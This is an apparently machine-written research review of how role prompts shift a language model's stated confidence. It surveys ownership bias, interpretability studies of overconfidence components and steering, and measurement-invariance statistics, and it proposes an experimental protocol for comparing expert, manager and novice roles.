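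One test by Fitz and colleagues comes close to measuring confidence, although they didn't ask the models for it. The models answered multiple-choice questions, and the experimenters then told them they were wrong. When prompted for high conscientiousness, the models got 82.9% right at first and backed down 29.3% of the time. When prompted for low conscientiousness, they got 75.6% right and backed down 76.1% of the time. How often they backed down changed far more than their accuracy did. But a model can also back down because it is playing someone careless who doesn't want to argue, so backing down is not the same as giving an answer a low probability of being right.

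## What changes inside a model when its stated confidence changes

The low-conscientiousness prompt in the relevance study didn't mention confidence, yet it lowered the models' stated confidence. A prompt could have this effect by changing a model's internal estimate of how likely it is to be right, or by changing only how the model turns that estimate into a number. Experiments on open models show that stated confidence can rise or fall while the answer stays the same. The idea that expert roles work this way is still a guess.

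### The same answer from the assistant or the user

One demonstration doesn't require looking inside the model. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, took multiple-choice questions from MMLU and presented each of the four options in turn as the answer. In one version, the answer was in the assistant's message, as if the model had given it. In the other, it was in the user's message with the question. They measured confidence in three ways:

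- **P(True):** the probability that the model assigns to "true" when asked whether the answer is correct.
- **Percentage:** a stated figure from 0% to 100%.
- **Words:** one of seven ratings from "very low" to "very high", converted to evenly spaced numbers.

The table gives averages over six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, in percentage points.

| Method | Extra confidence in the assistant's answer | ECE, assistant's answer | ECE, user's answer |
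|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 | 28.8 | 19.0 |
| Percentage | 18.1 | 60.8 | 42.9 |
| Words | 26.8 | 50.1 | 24.0 |

The paper's headline figure of "up to 26%" higher confidence appears to be the average for the method with the largest effect. Individual results on MMLU ranged from 1.5 to 46.1 points. The effect also appeared on math problems (GSM8K), questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and MMLU questions without answer options, with averages from 7.5 to 19.6 points. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, the effect ranged from 7.6 to 22.2 points.

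Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an "ownership bias", but for the percentage and word ratings, their prompts changed the wording as well as the position of the answer. The assistant version asked about "your answer" and the user version about "the answer", so some of the effect could come from the wording. The model also hadn't chosen the answers attributed to it, and three out of four were wrong.

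An earlier experiment used answers the model had chosen itself. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025), Gemma 3 12B chose between two latitudes for a city, then chose again with its first answer either visible or replaced by "xx". With the answer hidden and no new information, the model's token-probability confidence in its first choice was almost exactly what it should have been, but with the answer visible, it was 21 points too high.

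Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose getting the answer as usual, then presenting it in a user message when asking for confidence. Like answer-free confidence estimation, this remedy separates estimating confidence from answering, and it needs no retraining. The table shows how much it lowered ECE, but calibration was still poor. Because the researchers tested all four options for every question, exactly 25% of the answers were right. A program that always reported 25% would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.188. With the remedy, the models' average Brier scores were 0.208 for P(True), 0.352 for percentages and 0.181 for words, so only the word ratings did better than that program, and only slightly. The researchers didn't test the remedy with role prompts, so we don't know whether it reduces the effect of a role.

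### Components that push the number up

A language model processes text in layers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and blocks called MLPs transform it. The numbers they pass on are called activations, and the model computes its next token from those in the final layer.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the heads and MLPs that push stated confidence up. They used two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which answered factual questions and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. The search went as follows:

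1. Take the questions that the model got wrong. Copy each conversation, replacing the model's answer with the correct one and leaving everything else the same.
2. At the point where the model is about to give its rating, take the average score (logit) it assigns to high numbers, from 70 to 99, and subtract the average for low numbers, from 0 to 30. Call the difference $L$.
3. Keep the questions where inserting the correct answer made $L$ fall sharply. On these, the model favored high ratings more after its own wrong answer than after the right one.
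4. Estimate how much each connection between two components contributed to the difference, then add up the connections of each component and rank the components.

For a connection from component $a$ to component $b$, the estimate is

$$\text{score}(a \to b) = \left(\text{out}_a^{\text{own}} - \text{out}_a^{\text{correct}}\right) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial\, \text{in}_b}$$

The bracketed term is the change in $a$'s output. The derivative measures how sensitive $L$ is to $b$'s input, averaged over several steps between the two conversations.

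Eight of Qwen's top ten components and seven of Llama's were the same on all three question sets. Most were in the middle and late layers. In a technique called steering, Zhao and colleagues then adjusted the top ten components while the model produced its rating, by subtracting part of the average difference between the two kinds of conversation. The table gives ECE in percentage points before steering and at the best steering strength for each case.

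| Question set | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA (short factual questions) | 49.2 → 11.1 | 57.0 → 2.0 |
| NQOpen (questions from Google searches) | 55.1 → 10.3 | 50.7 → 8.8 |
| MMLU | 28.1 → 18.8 | 17.1 → 7.4 |

The researchers intervened after the model had answered, so its accuracy couldn't change. This is strong evidence that stated confidence can change while the answers stay the same. But the ratings didn't always become more informative. When the researchers increased the steering strength for Llama on PopQA from 0.5 to 0.6, ECE improved from 6.3 to 2.0 points, but the Brier score worsened from 0.146 to 0.161. Since the answers were the same, the ratings had probably become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

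Zhao and colleagues describe the components as largely insensitive to correctness because of a control experiment with Qwen on PopQA. They replaced the model's wrong answer with four different things and measured the fall in $L$:

| Replacement | Fall in $L$ | Top-ten components in common with the original search |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 8.50 | 10 |
| Another name for the correct answer | 8.24 | 9 |
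| Plausible wrong answer | 7.71 | 10 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | 8.68 | 7 |

Replacing the model's own answer with an unrelated phrase lowered confidence as much as replacing it with the correct answer, so the drop came from removing the model's answer. Because the replacements were still in the assistant's message, the ownership effect can't come only from the answer's position. It must also depend on whether the model would have given that answer.

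The description applies to these components, not to everything that affects confidence. The researchers excluded questions where inserting the correct answer raised confidence. When they analyzed those questions separately, none of the top ten components matched the original top ten. The main results come from models with 3 billion parameters, although steering worked about as well on Qwen2.5-7B, where it cut ECE on PopQA from 64.7 points to 6.8.

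### When the model computes its confidence

A model could compute its confidence when asked, or compute it earlier and then retrieve the result. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence for retrieval, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. The model received a trivia question and its own answer, then chose a confidence category.

In one experiment, the researchers copied the activations at the line break after the answer from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one. Stated confidence fell, although the text of the question and answer was unchanged. In another, they blocked the model from attending to the question and answer as it gave its rating, which had no more effect than blocking attention to an irrelevant token. The model therefore seems to have stored its confidence just after the answer, before any request for it. The activations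 after the answer explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while the token probabilities explained 10%, so the stored information was more than a copy of those probabilities.

This suggests that a role could change either what the model stores or how the model later turns that into a number. A role in the system message comes before the answer, so it could do either. A role introduced after the answer can't change what is already stored, because these models process each token using only the text before it. If an expert role raised stated confidence equally in both positions, it would probably be affecting the later step.

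### Separate signals for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained two probes, each a weighted sum of Qwen2.5-7B's activations. One predicted how often the model would get a question right in 50 attempts, and the other predicted its stated confidence. Both worked reasonably well, but their weights pointed in nearly perpendicular directions, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).

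Miao and Ungar also changed stated confidence by steering. For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, average stated confidence was 48.5% without steering, 88.3% with strong upward steering and 18.9% with strong downward steering. In these tests, the model rated its confidence without answering the questions. When it did both in one reply, steering also reduced its accuracy, so intervening on confidence can affect answers if it happens early enough.

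The researchers found the steering direction by comparing the model's activations under 11 prompts with instructions to be more or less confident. The direction may therefore partly represent an instruction to sound sure. That would be useful for studying roles, because a role prompt might work like such an instruction.

Stated confidence is also only loosely related to token probabilities. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* reports an average correlation of 0.135 between the two across individual questions in 30 models. Three models were also tested with added remarks, of which praise such as "You are a genius" comes closest to an expert role. Praise lowered the correlation from 0.27 to 0.13, but it raised average stated confidence only 0.15 points more than irrelevant remarks did, on a scale of 10.

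### Does confidence affect what a model does?

If a role changes the confidence a model acts on, not just the number it reports, the model's decisions should change too. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) studied the decision to abstain. GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model answered 1,000 four-option questions, then were given the same questions with a fifth option to abstain.

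Models abstained more often on questions where their confidence had been low the first time. Token-probability confidence and stated confidence each helped predict abstention after accounting for the other. In Gemma, steering toward high confidence reduced abstention, and steering toward low confidence increased it.

The steering result is less conclusive than it seems because of how the researchers found the direction. They contrasted questions where the model strongly preferred its best answer over abstaining with questions where it only slightly did. Steering along that direction should therefore change abstention even if the direction doesn't represent confidence. The finding that stated confidence predicts abstention doesn't have this problem, but it is a correlation.

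Abstention could still help check how a role affects the model. If an expert role raises stated confidence by 20 points and the model abstains just as often, the role has probably changed only the stated confidence. A change in abstention would be harder to interpret, since a model playing a layman may abstain only because a layman would.

### Directions that correspond to occupations

Roles also change a model's activations. In *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026) studied these changes in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They assigned six roles, including a mergers lawyer, a professor of corporate law and a general professor, and asked the same questions under each role. For each question, they subtracted the model's activations under its default prompt from those under the role prompt. They then took a weighted average of the differences to get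 a direction, or "role vector", for each occupation.

The directions were consistent across 30 repetitions for each role. Every result was closer to its own role's average than to any other role's, even for the two legal roles. The researchers then added the directions to the activations without a role prompt, and a language model judged whether the answers fit the role. The share that fit rose by up to 22.8 points for Qwen but by no more than 7.0 for Llama. At best, this worked as well as a role prompt for Qwen and about 20 points worse than one for Llama. A direction can therefore identify a role reliably without giving much control over the model's behavior.

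Sampedro Mazon and colleagues measured how well answers fit a role and how long the role lasted in a conversation, but not confidence or calibration. Their roles differ in occupation, not in level of expertise, so none of the vectors represents the difference between an expert and a novice. The default prompt isn't a neutral starting point either. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes the default assistant as a character that a model can drift away from.

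In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures such as Darwin and used probes to estimate whether the models' activations represented statements as true or false. Role prompts changed what the models claimed but had little effect on these representations. An expert role might similarly change a model's stated confidence with little effect on its internal signal of accuracy. However, truth and confidence are different, and the study didn't test this.

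### Tracing an expert role to the number

Experiments show that changing certain components or directions inside a model changes its stated confidence, and that role prompts produce recognizable changes in activations. The connection between these two findings is an inference, because no study seems to have traced the effect of an expert role through these components to the confidence number a model reports.

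Qwen2.5-7B would be a convenient model for such a study. Researchers have already found occupational directions, overconfidence components and stored confidence in it, and have trained probes for its accuracy. The experiment could go like this:

1. Collect the model's answers to a few thousand factual questions without a role, and use the same answers in every condition.
2. Place an expert or novice role before each question and answer, and ask for the probability that the answer matches the answer key. Use several wordings of each role, and add an unrelated occupation as a control. Continue only if expert and novice roles produce different numbers.
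3. Rerun each expert conversation, but replace the activations of the ten overconfidence components with those from the matching novice conversation. As a control, do the same with ten random components from the same layers.
4. In a separate run, replace the activations at the line break after the answer, where the model seems to store its confidence.
5. Use the accuracy probe to check whether the role also changed the internal signal of being right.

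The share of the role's effect that passes through the replaced activations is roughly

$$\text{share} = \frac{c_{\text{expert}} - c_{\text{replaced}}}{c_{\text{expert}} - c_{\text{novice}}}$$

where each $c$ is average stated confidence. Suppose the model states 90% as an expert and 60% as a novice, and the replacement in step 3 brings the expert's figure down to 66%. The share is then 24/30, or 80%. If the random components gave a share near zero and the accuracy probe barely moved, the role would be raising the number without any sign that the model had become more likely to be right. A large share in step 4 would mean that the role had already affected the confidence stored after the answer.

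The ten components might also account for very little. In *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026), persona prompts changed how empathetic a model's replies were, but mostly without moving its activations along the direction the researchers had found for steering empathy. If expert roles also work through a different mechanism, the researchers could repeat Zhao and colleagues' search, comparing expert and novice conversations instead of wrong and right answers.

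## How to test whether confidence means the same thing under each role

Tracing a role through a model's activations requires access to the model's internals, which the companies behind most commercial models don't provide. Psychologists face a similar problem because they can't observe an attitude or ability directly, only answers to a questionnaire. They use tests of measurement invariance to check whether the answers reflect the attitude or ability in the same way in every group. The same tests can compare the confidence a model states as an expert, a manager and a novice, but they can't show on their own whether the model is calibrated in any of these roles.

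Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain the standard definition, which dates from 1993, in a critique of giving human personality tests to language models. Let $x$ be the stated confidence, $r$ the role and $\eta$ the latent confidence, the unobserved quantity that the method assumes lies behind the stated numbers. Stated confidence is invariant if

$$F(x \mid \eta, r) = F(x \mid \eta)$$

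where $F$ is the distribution of stated numbers. In other words, if latent confidence is the same, the role makes no difference to how likely each number is.

### From latent confidence to a stated number

Suppose a researcher sorts questions into blocks, such as physics, law and history, and records average stated confidence on each block. Confirmatory factor analysis, the usual method, assumes that

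$$x_{ijr} = \nu_{jr} + \lambda_{jr}\,\eta_{ir} + \varepsilon_{ijr}$$

Here $x_{ijr}$ is the stated confidence of respondent $i$ on block $j$ in role $r$. For now, we can treat the respondents as several hundred different language models. The intercept $\nu_{jr}$ is the average stated confidence when latent confidence is zero. The loading $\lambda_{jr}$ is how many points stated confidence rises when latent confidence rises by one point. The error $\varepsilon_{ijr}$ covers everything else. Latent confidence has no natural units, so the researcher fixes one loading at 1 and sets average latent confidence to zero in one role.

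If $\alpha_r$ is the average latent confidence in role $r$, the average stated confidence on a block is

$$\mu_{jr} = \nu_{jr} + \lambda_{jr}\,\alpha_r$$

A role can therefore raise stated confidence on a block by raising latent confidence, or by changing the intercept or loading. To separate these, the researcher fits a series of models, each holding more parameters equal across roles than the last. *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2023) describes four levels of invariance and the comparisons each permits.

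| Level | Equal across roles | Permitted comparison | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which blocks reflect latent confidence | None | As an expert, the model's confidence on law is unrelated to its confidence on other blocks |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How latent confidence varies with something else, such as difficulty | As a novice, the model's confidence on law hardly responds to latent confidence |
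| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average latent confidence | As a manager, the model adds 10 points on law only |
| Residual (strict) | Also the error variances | Same as scalar | As a novice, the model gives more erratic numbers |

Configural invariance can fail when an item means different things to two groups. *Assessing measurement invariance of familism and parental respect across race/ethnicity in adolescents* gives the example of "fussy", which means picky in British English and easily upset in American English. A request for confidence could also have two meanings, if a model rates its own answers in one role and predicts a layman's score in another. But the configural test could miss this, because predictions about laymen might rise and fall together across the blocks just as the model's own confidence does.

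Scalar invariance allows comparisons of average confidence between roles, but not of single confidence statements. Sočan, in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, shows that the same total score can imply different latent values in two groups unless the groups also have equal latent averages and equally reliable scores. Suppose stated confidence is latent confidence plus random error, latent confidence accounts for 70% of the variance in each role, and average stated confidence is 80% as an expert and 60% as a novice. When the model states 80% as an expert, the best estimate of its latent confidence is 80%. When it states 80% as a novice, the best estimate is 60 + 0.7 × 20, or 74%, because a number far above average is probably partly random error. This problem affects any program that applies one cut-off to both roles, because it compares single statements.

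### How much worse the fit can get

Forcing parameters to be equal always makes the model fit somewhat worse, and the researcher has to decide how much is too much. In large samples, a chi-square test will reject invariance over trivial differences. Most researchers therefore look at the change in two fit indices:

$$\text{CFI} = 1 - \frac{T - df}{T_0 - df_0}, \qquad \text{RMSEA} = \sqrt{G}\,\sqrt{\frac{T - df}{df\,(N - G)}}$$

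$T$ is the model's chi-square misfit and $df$ is its degrees of freedom. $T_0$ and $df_0$ are the same quantities for a model in which the blocks are unrelated. $N$ is the total number of respondents and $G$ is the number of groups. By the usual rule, a level of invariance holds if CFI falls by no more than 0.01 and RMSEA rises by no more than 0.015.

These cutoffs come from simulations. *Evaluating Goodness-of-Fit Indexes for Testing Measurement Invariance* (2002) examined how fit indices change when a researcher adds such constraints, and Chen (2007), in *Sensitivity of goodness of fit indexes to lack of measurement invariance*, recommended cutoffs based on two more simulation studies. According to *Comparing RMSEA-Based Indices for Assessing Measurement Invariance in Confirmatory Factor Models*, the RMSEA limit of 0.015 was for testing loadings with more than 300 respondents, equal groups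 and differences in both directions. The limit was 0.010 for smaller samples with unequal groups and differences in one direction. A role experiment has equal groups, but a role may well shift every block in the same direction, in which case the experiment matches neither set of conditions.

Meade, Johnson and Braddy (2008) found in *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance* that a much stricter CFI limit of 0.002 worked well in their simulations. The choice of limit can determine the test's result. In an invented example comparing two roles, with six blocks and 500 respondents per role, the model with unrelated blocks has a chi-square of 3,030 on 30 degrees of freedom.

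| | Metric model | Scalar model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square (degrees of freedom) | 63 (23) | 93 (28) | 30 (5), p < 0.001 |
| CFI | 0.987 | 0.978 | −0.008 |
| RMSEA | 0.059 | 0.068 | +0.009 |

Scalar invariance holds under the usual rule but fails under the 0.002 limit and the chi-square test. *Dynamic Measurement Invariance Cutoffs for Two-Group Fit Index Differences* argues that no fixed cutoff works well across models and samples. It proposes simulating data that resemble the researcher's own and deriving the cutoffs from those.

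### When only some items differ

Full scalar invariance is uncommon, even among people. *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science* (2025) reports that only 26% of 174 new tests on published comparisons reached it. The paper warns that reported differences between experimental groups may therefore reflect more than the quantity the researchers meant to measure.

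A common fallback is partial invariance. Some methodologists accept comparing latent averages if at least two indicators (here, blocks) have the same loadings and intercepts in every group, even if the rest differ. Leitgöb and colleagues note that simulation results conflict on whether two are enough. They also describe methods that allow small differences in all parameters, or that assume most parameters are equal and a few differ.

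Researchers who work with item response theory, the statistics behind many educational tests, look for the same problem one item at a time. An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if people with the same level of the trait, but from different groups, have different chances of giving a particular response. For ordered responses, such as confidence ratings from "very low" to "very high", a common choice is the graded response model:

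$$P(x_j \ge k \mid \theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta - b_{jk})}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the trait, $a_j$ is how sharply responses to item $j$ depend on it, and $b_{jk}$ is the trait level above which a response of $k$ or higher is more likely than not. The $a_j$ correspond to loadings and the $b_{jk}$ to intercepts. If a role shifts all the $b_{jk}$ by the same amount and leaves $a_j$ unchanged, the DIF is uniform. If the role changes $a_j$, the DIF is nonuniform, meaning that the size or direction of the effect depends on the trait level.

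*Development of a Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement Information System (PROMIS®) short form* describes a practical test, applied to questions about physical function. The researchers predicted each response from the person's estimated level of function, then added the person's group, then added the interaction between the two. They flagged an item for differential item functioning (DIF) if the additions raised a measure of explained variation by at least 2%. In a test of confidence, the group would be the role, and the items would be individual questions or different ways of asking for confidence. *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (2026) recommends keeping an item if its DIF has almost no effect on total scores.

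Many DIF tests need an anchor, a set of items that the researcher assumes work the same way in both groups. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) explains that the anchor lets the model identify the latent distribution. Other methods don't require the researcher to name such items, and may assume only that most items work the same way. Without an anchor or another assumption of this kind, a higher latent average in one group can be indistinguishable from a change in the items. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026) gives an example with five items, two of which show uniform DIF. Raising one group's latent average by 0.8 and adjusting the item parameters to compensate leaves the distribution of responses unchanged. Researchers can tell from the data that two items have shifted relative to each other, but not which of them shifted.

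### Three blocks and two roles

Suppose a model has the same accuracy in every role, and the same loadings of 1, 0.8 and 0.5 on three blocks. All the figures in this example are invented.

| | Physics | Law | History | Average gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loading | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | |
| Accuracy | 90% | 80% | 70% | |
| Confidence without a role | 80% | 70% | 60% | −10 |
| Confidence as an expert | 90% | 78% | 65% | −2.3 |
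| Confidence as a manager | 90% | 80% | 70% | 0 |

The expert role raises stated confidence by 10, 8 and 5 points. A 10-point rise in latent confidence would produce exactly these changes, because 10 × 1 = 10, 10 × 0.8 = 8 and 10 × 0.5 = 5. The intercepts can stay the same, so the expert role passes the scalar test.

The manager role adds 10 points to every block. Latent confidence would have to rise by 10 points for physics, 12.5 for law and 20 for history to explain this. If the blocks are weighted equally, the single rise that fits best is 12.2 points, which predicts changes of 12.2, 9.7 and 6.1. The prediction for history is almost four points too low, so with enough data the manager role fails the test.

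But the manager role removes the confidence gap on every block, while the expert role leaves the model slightly underconfident. A role can therefore change calibration and still pass the test, or fail it without making calibration worse. If the model had started with no gap on any block, the expert role would have made it overconfident by 7.7 points and the manager role by 10.

The result also depends on the loadings. If all three were 1, a latent rise of 10 points would explain the manager's numbers perfectly, and that role would pass too. When the loadings are similar, the test therefore can't detect a constant added to every number, although this may be the simplest way for a role to change how a model reports its confidence. The expert's pass also doesn't prove that the model became surer of its answers, because a tendency to report higher numbers would pass too if its effect on each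 block happened to be proportional to the loading.

Partial invariance doesn't make the manager comparison reliable, because the estimated rise in latent confidence depends on which subject the researcher uses as the anchor. The rise is 10 points with physics, 12.5 with law and 20 with history.

A real study also needs at least four blocks. With only three as indicators, a model with one latent variable has as many parameters as there are variances and covariances to explain, so it fits almost any data and cannot be used to test configural invariance.

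### Why the test needs an outside anchor

Invariance tests can detect a treatment that affects only part of a test. In two of the five experiments on people in *Measurement Invariance Testing Works* (2024), some participants watched a video that explained the rules behind a type of visual puzzle. The video raised their scores on those puzzles but not on the rest of the test, so their puzzle scores were too high for their general level of intelligence and invariance failed badly. If a treatment had raised every score in proportion to its loading on general intelligence, invariance would have held, and the researchers would have concluded that intelligence had risen.

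*Don't let MI be misunderstood* treats invariance as a question about causes, which suits role experiments because the experimenter assigns the role. A role could change latent confidence, which then changes the stated number, or it could change the number directly. Invariance means there is no direct effect. But the researcher infers latent confidence from the stated numbers, so a direct effect on all of them in the right proportions looks like a change in latent confidence. The anchor has to come from something other than confidence reports, because a role could directly affect all of those too.

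Accuracy is the most useful anchor for anyone who acts on the numbers. With $y = 1$ for a right answer, the requirement is

$$P(y = 1 \mid x, r) = P(y = 1 \mid x)$$

so that 80% confidence goes with the same share of right answers in every role. This is a different property from measurement invariance, which starts from latent confidence and asks about the stated number. A user starts from the stated number and wants to know about the answer.

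Answer consistency, the share of repeated runs that give the same answer, is better evidence than stated confidence of whether the model has become surer. If a role raises both, it is less likely that only the model's reporting has changed. But consistency can rise for other reasons. A triage model that answers "emergency" to almost everything in its physician role will be very consistent, even if it can't tell urgent cases from routine ones, so it's safer to report accuracy as well.

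### Choosing the respondents

Factor analysis needs many respondents who differ from one another. In a human study, each person is a respondent, but Sühr and colleagues point out that researchers haven't agreed on whether a language model is one individual or a population.

The sample is small if each model counts as one respondent. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) ran 25 models 15 times each. It found the same five factors when it averaged the runs and repeated the analysis with one row per model. This supports the questionnaire's five-factor structure, but 25 rows are few for estimating loadings and intercepts separately in each role.

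Repeated runs of one model are easy to collect but work poorly as respondents. At temperature zero, where a model always picks its most probable next token, runs are nearly identical, so there is almost no variation to analyze. A higher temperature adds random variation, but if the model rates each block in a separate conversation, the variation on one block is unrelated to the variation on another, and there is no common factor to find. Putting all the blocks in one conversation creates correlations, but perhaps only because the model repeats its earlier ratings.

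Another option is to vary the persona. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models the questionnaire answers of 272 people, one person at a time, and had the models complete other questionnaires as that person. This produces variation without randomness in the replies. In a study of roles, however, it would add a second persona to the one being tested.

For a single model, the best choice is to treat each question as a respondent and different requests for confidence as the indicators. Latent confidence then varies between easy and hard questions, even at temperature zero. A request's loading shows how strongly the replies to it follow the confidence common to all the requests. The arithmetic of the three-block example still applies, with requests in place of blocks.

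The same questions appear under every role, which violates the standard multigroup method's assumption that groups are independent. Psychologists have this problem when they test the same people before and after a treatment. The solution is to put all roles in one model and let the errors for the same request correlate across roles. *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention* describes the key comparison for such designs, between a model that lets every intercept change and one that lets only the latent average change. If the second fits much worse, the latent average can't explain all the changes.

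*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) calls factor-analytic fit and invariance "both trivial and irrelevant" as signs of how well a model can simulate personalities, partly because human samples often fail the same tests. This is a reasonable objection to using fit as a score for realism, but it has less force when a researcher compares a model with itself in two roles, because that comparison doesn't use human data.

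*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) requires invariance tests when a study interprets a difference in averages as a difference in the underlying quantity. It treats comparisons between variants of a prompt as a matter of reliability. In a role experiment, the claim that an expert role makes a model more confident than a novice role is about the underlying quantity, so it needs an invariance test. Two wordings of the expert role should give similar results, and checking that they do is a test of reliability.

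### Confidence near the top of the scale

Models often state confidence between 80% and 100% and use only a few round numbers, which can make an invariant role look non-invariant. Suppose a role raises latent confidence enough to add 10 points in every block, but the model starts at 95%, 85% and 70% in three blocks. Stated confidence can't go above 100%, so it rises by 5, 10 and 10 points, and the first block seems to behave differently.

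Ordinal models handle this better. They assume a continuous response behind each reply and estimate the thresholds at which it moves from one category to the next:

$$x = k \quad \text{if} \quad \tau_k < x^{*} \le \tau_{k+1}, \qquad x^{*} = \nu + \lambda\eta + \varepsilon$$

The scalar test then requires equal thresholds as well as equal loadings. With three or more categories, that is enough to compare latent averages, but comparing raw averages also requires equal error variances. *Fit Index Criteria for Multisample SEM with Ordinal Data* warns that the usual fit cutoffs, which were derived from continuous data, often work poorly with ordinal responses.

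If a language model reports 95% confidence in every answer, no statistical model can recover its underlying confidence. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (Cacioli, 2026) recommends checking for this first. Cacioli had 20 models answer 524 items, then asked whether they would keep or withdraw each answer and whether they would bet on it. Four models failed the screen, including Qwen 80B Think, which kept 97.4% of its wrong answers. Among the models that passed or were borderline, keeping an answer had an average correlation of only 0.18 with being right, so passing is weak evidence that a model's confidence tracks its accuracy.

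### A protocol for expert, manager and novice roles

The role wordings need as much care as the statistics. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, combined five personas with five equivalent wordings of each part of a personality-test prompt, on 13 open models. For a substantial share of items, changes that should not have mattered, such as rewording the task or changing the option symbols, accounted for more of the explained variation than the personas did. A study of confidence could use the same kind of design, with five wordings of each role along these lines:

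| Role | Two of the five wordings |
|---|---|
| Expert | "You are an expert in this subject." "You have done research in this field for 20 years." |
| Manager | "You are a department manager." "You run a team of twelve people." |
| Novice | "You are new to this subject." "You started studying this field last week." |
| Control | "You live near the coast." "You have two brothers." |

None of the wordings mentions confidence, and the manager wordings don't imply any knowledge of the subject. The control shows what an extra sentence does by itself. The experiment could then go like this:

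1. **Collect answers.** Have the model answer 1,000 questions of varied difficulty without a role, and keep these answers for every condition. Accuracy then can't change with the role.
2. **Ask for confidence in four ways.** For each answer, ask for the probability that it matches the answer key, the probability that it doesn't, the number of ten similar answers that would match, and a rating in words. Reverse the second so that high numbers always mean high confidence. Use a separate conversation for each request. With 20 role prompts and one prompt without a role, this makes 84,000 ratings.
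3. **Screen the ratings.** Check that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones in each role, and that the model uses more than one or two values. Group the ratings into about five ordered categories.
4. **Compare wordings of the same role.** Test invariance between pairs of expert wordings, then do the same for the other roles. If these comparisons fail, a failure between expert and novice is not evidence of an effect of expertise.
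5. **Compare the roles.** Fit the configural, metric, scalar and residual models in turn, with questions as respondents and correlated errors across roles. Repeat for each of the five sets of wordings. Choose cutoffs by simulation before looking at the results, and report the usual ones too.
6. **Look for partial invariance.** If the scalar model fails, find the requests responsible and estimate the latent difference with several choices of anchor. If the estimates disagree widely, don't report a single figure.
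7. **Use the outside anchors.** Compare the share of right answers at each level of stated confidence across roles. Then have the model answer the questions again in each role, 20 times each at a temperature above zero, to find out whether accuracy and consistency change when it produces the answers itself. An equivalence test can show whether any change in accuracy is small enough to ignore.

More questions won't make up for too few wordings. Suppose that the five expert wordings give average confidence of 80%, 82%, 85%, 88% and 90%, and the five novice wordings give 69%, 70%, 74%, 79% and 83%. The averages are 85% and 75%, a difference of 10 points. Treating the wordings as a sample of all possible wordings gives a standard error of

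$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{17.0}{5} + \frac{35.5}{5}} \approx 3.2 \text{ points}$$

where 17.0 and 35.5 are the variances between wordings. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 18 points, however many questions the model rated. With one wording per role, the researcher could have found a difference anywhere from −3 to 21 points and had no way to tell how much of it came from the wording.

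The invariance test and the accuracy anchor together determine what a developer can do with the numbers.

| Scalar invariance | Share right at the same stated confidence | What a developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Holds | Same in every role | Use one cut-off for all roles |
| Holds | Differs by role | Compare latent averages, but correct the numbers separately for each role |
| Fails | Same in every role | Use one cut-off for the request tested, but don't compare latent averages |
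| Fails | Differs by role | Correct the numbers separately for each role and each request |

The manager role is most informative when compared with the control. If both raise stated confidence by four points, any extra sentence may have that effect. If the manager role raises it by 12 points and the control by one, the model probably associates rank with certainty.

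## What invariance tests on language models have found

Nobody seems to have run an invariance test on the confidence that a language model states in the roles of expert, manager and novice; searches of recent preprints and the web found none. Xu and colleagues found that stated confidence shifted between expert and layman roles while accuracy stayed similar. That shift is the obvious candidate for a test, but they collected only one kind of estimate from three models, which is too little data for a factor model.

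The evidence is therefore indirect. Some of it compares confidence between models that have no assigned role. The rest comes mostly from personality and attitude questionnaires that models answered under different personas.

### Confidence judgments from 20 models

The closest work on confidence is *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026). It tested 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Gemini 3.1 Pro, on questions from six benchmarks covering general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming. Before answering each question, the models were asked whether they could get it right and replied yes or no.

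Yes-or-no replies are awkward to correlate. Suppose model A says yes to 80% of the questions and model B says yes to 40%, all of them questions that A also says yes to. The two models could rank the questions by difficulty in exactly the same way, yet the ordinary correlation between their replies is only 0.41. Moran and Whiting instead used the tetrachoric correlation, which assumes that model $i$ has a continuous signal $Z_i$ and a threshold $\tau_i$:

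$$\text{reply}_i = \text{yes} \quad \text{if} \quad Z_i > \tau_i, \qquad Z_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$$

The method estimates the correlation between the signals, not the replies. In the example, it is 1.

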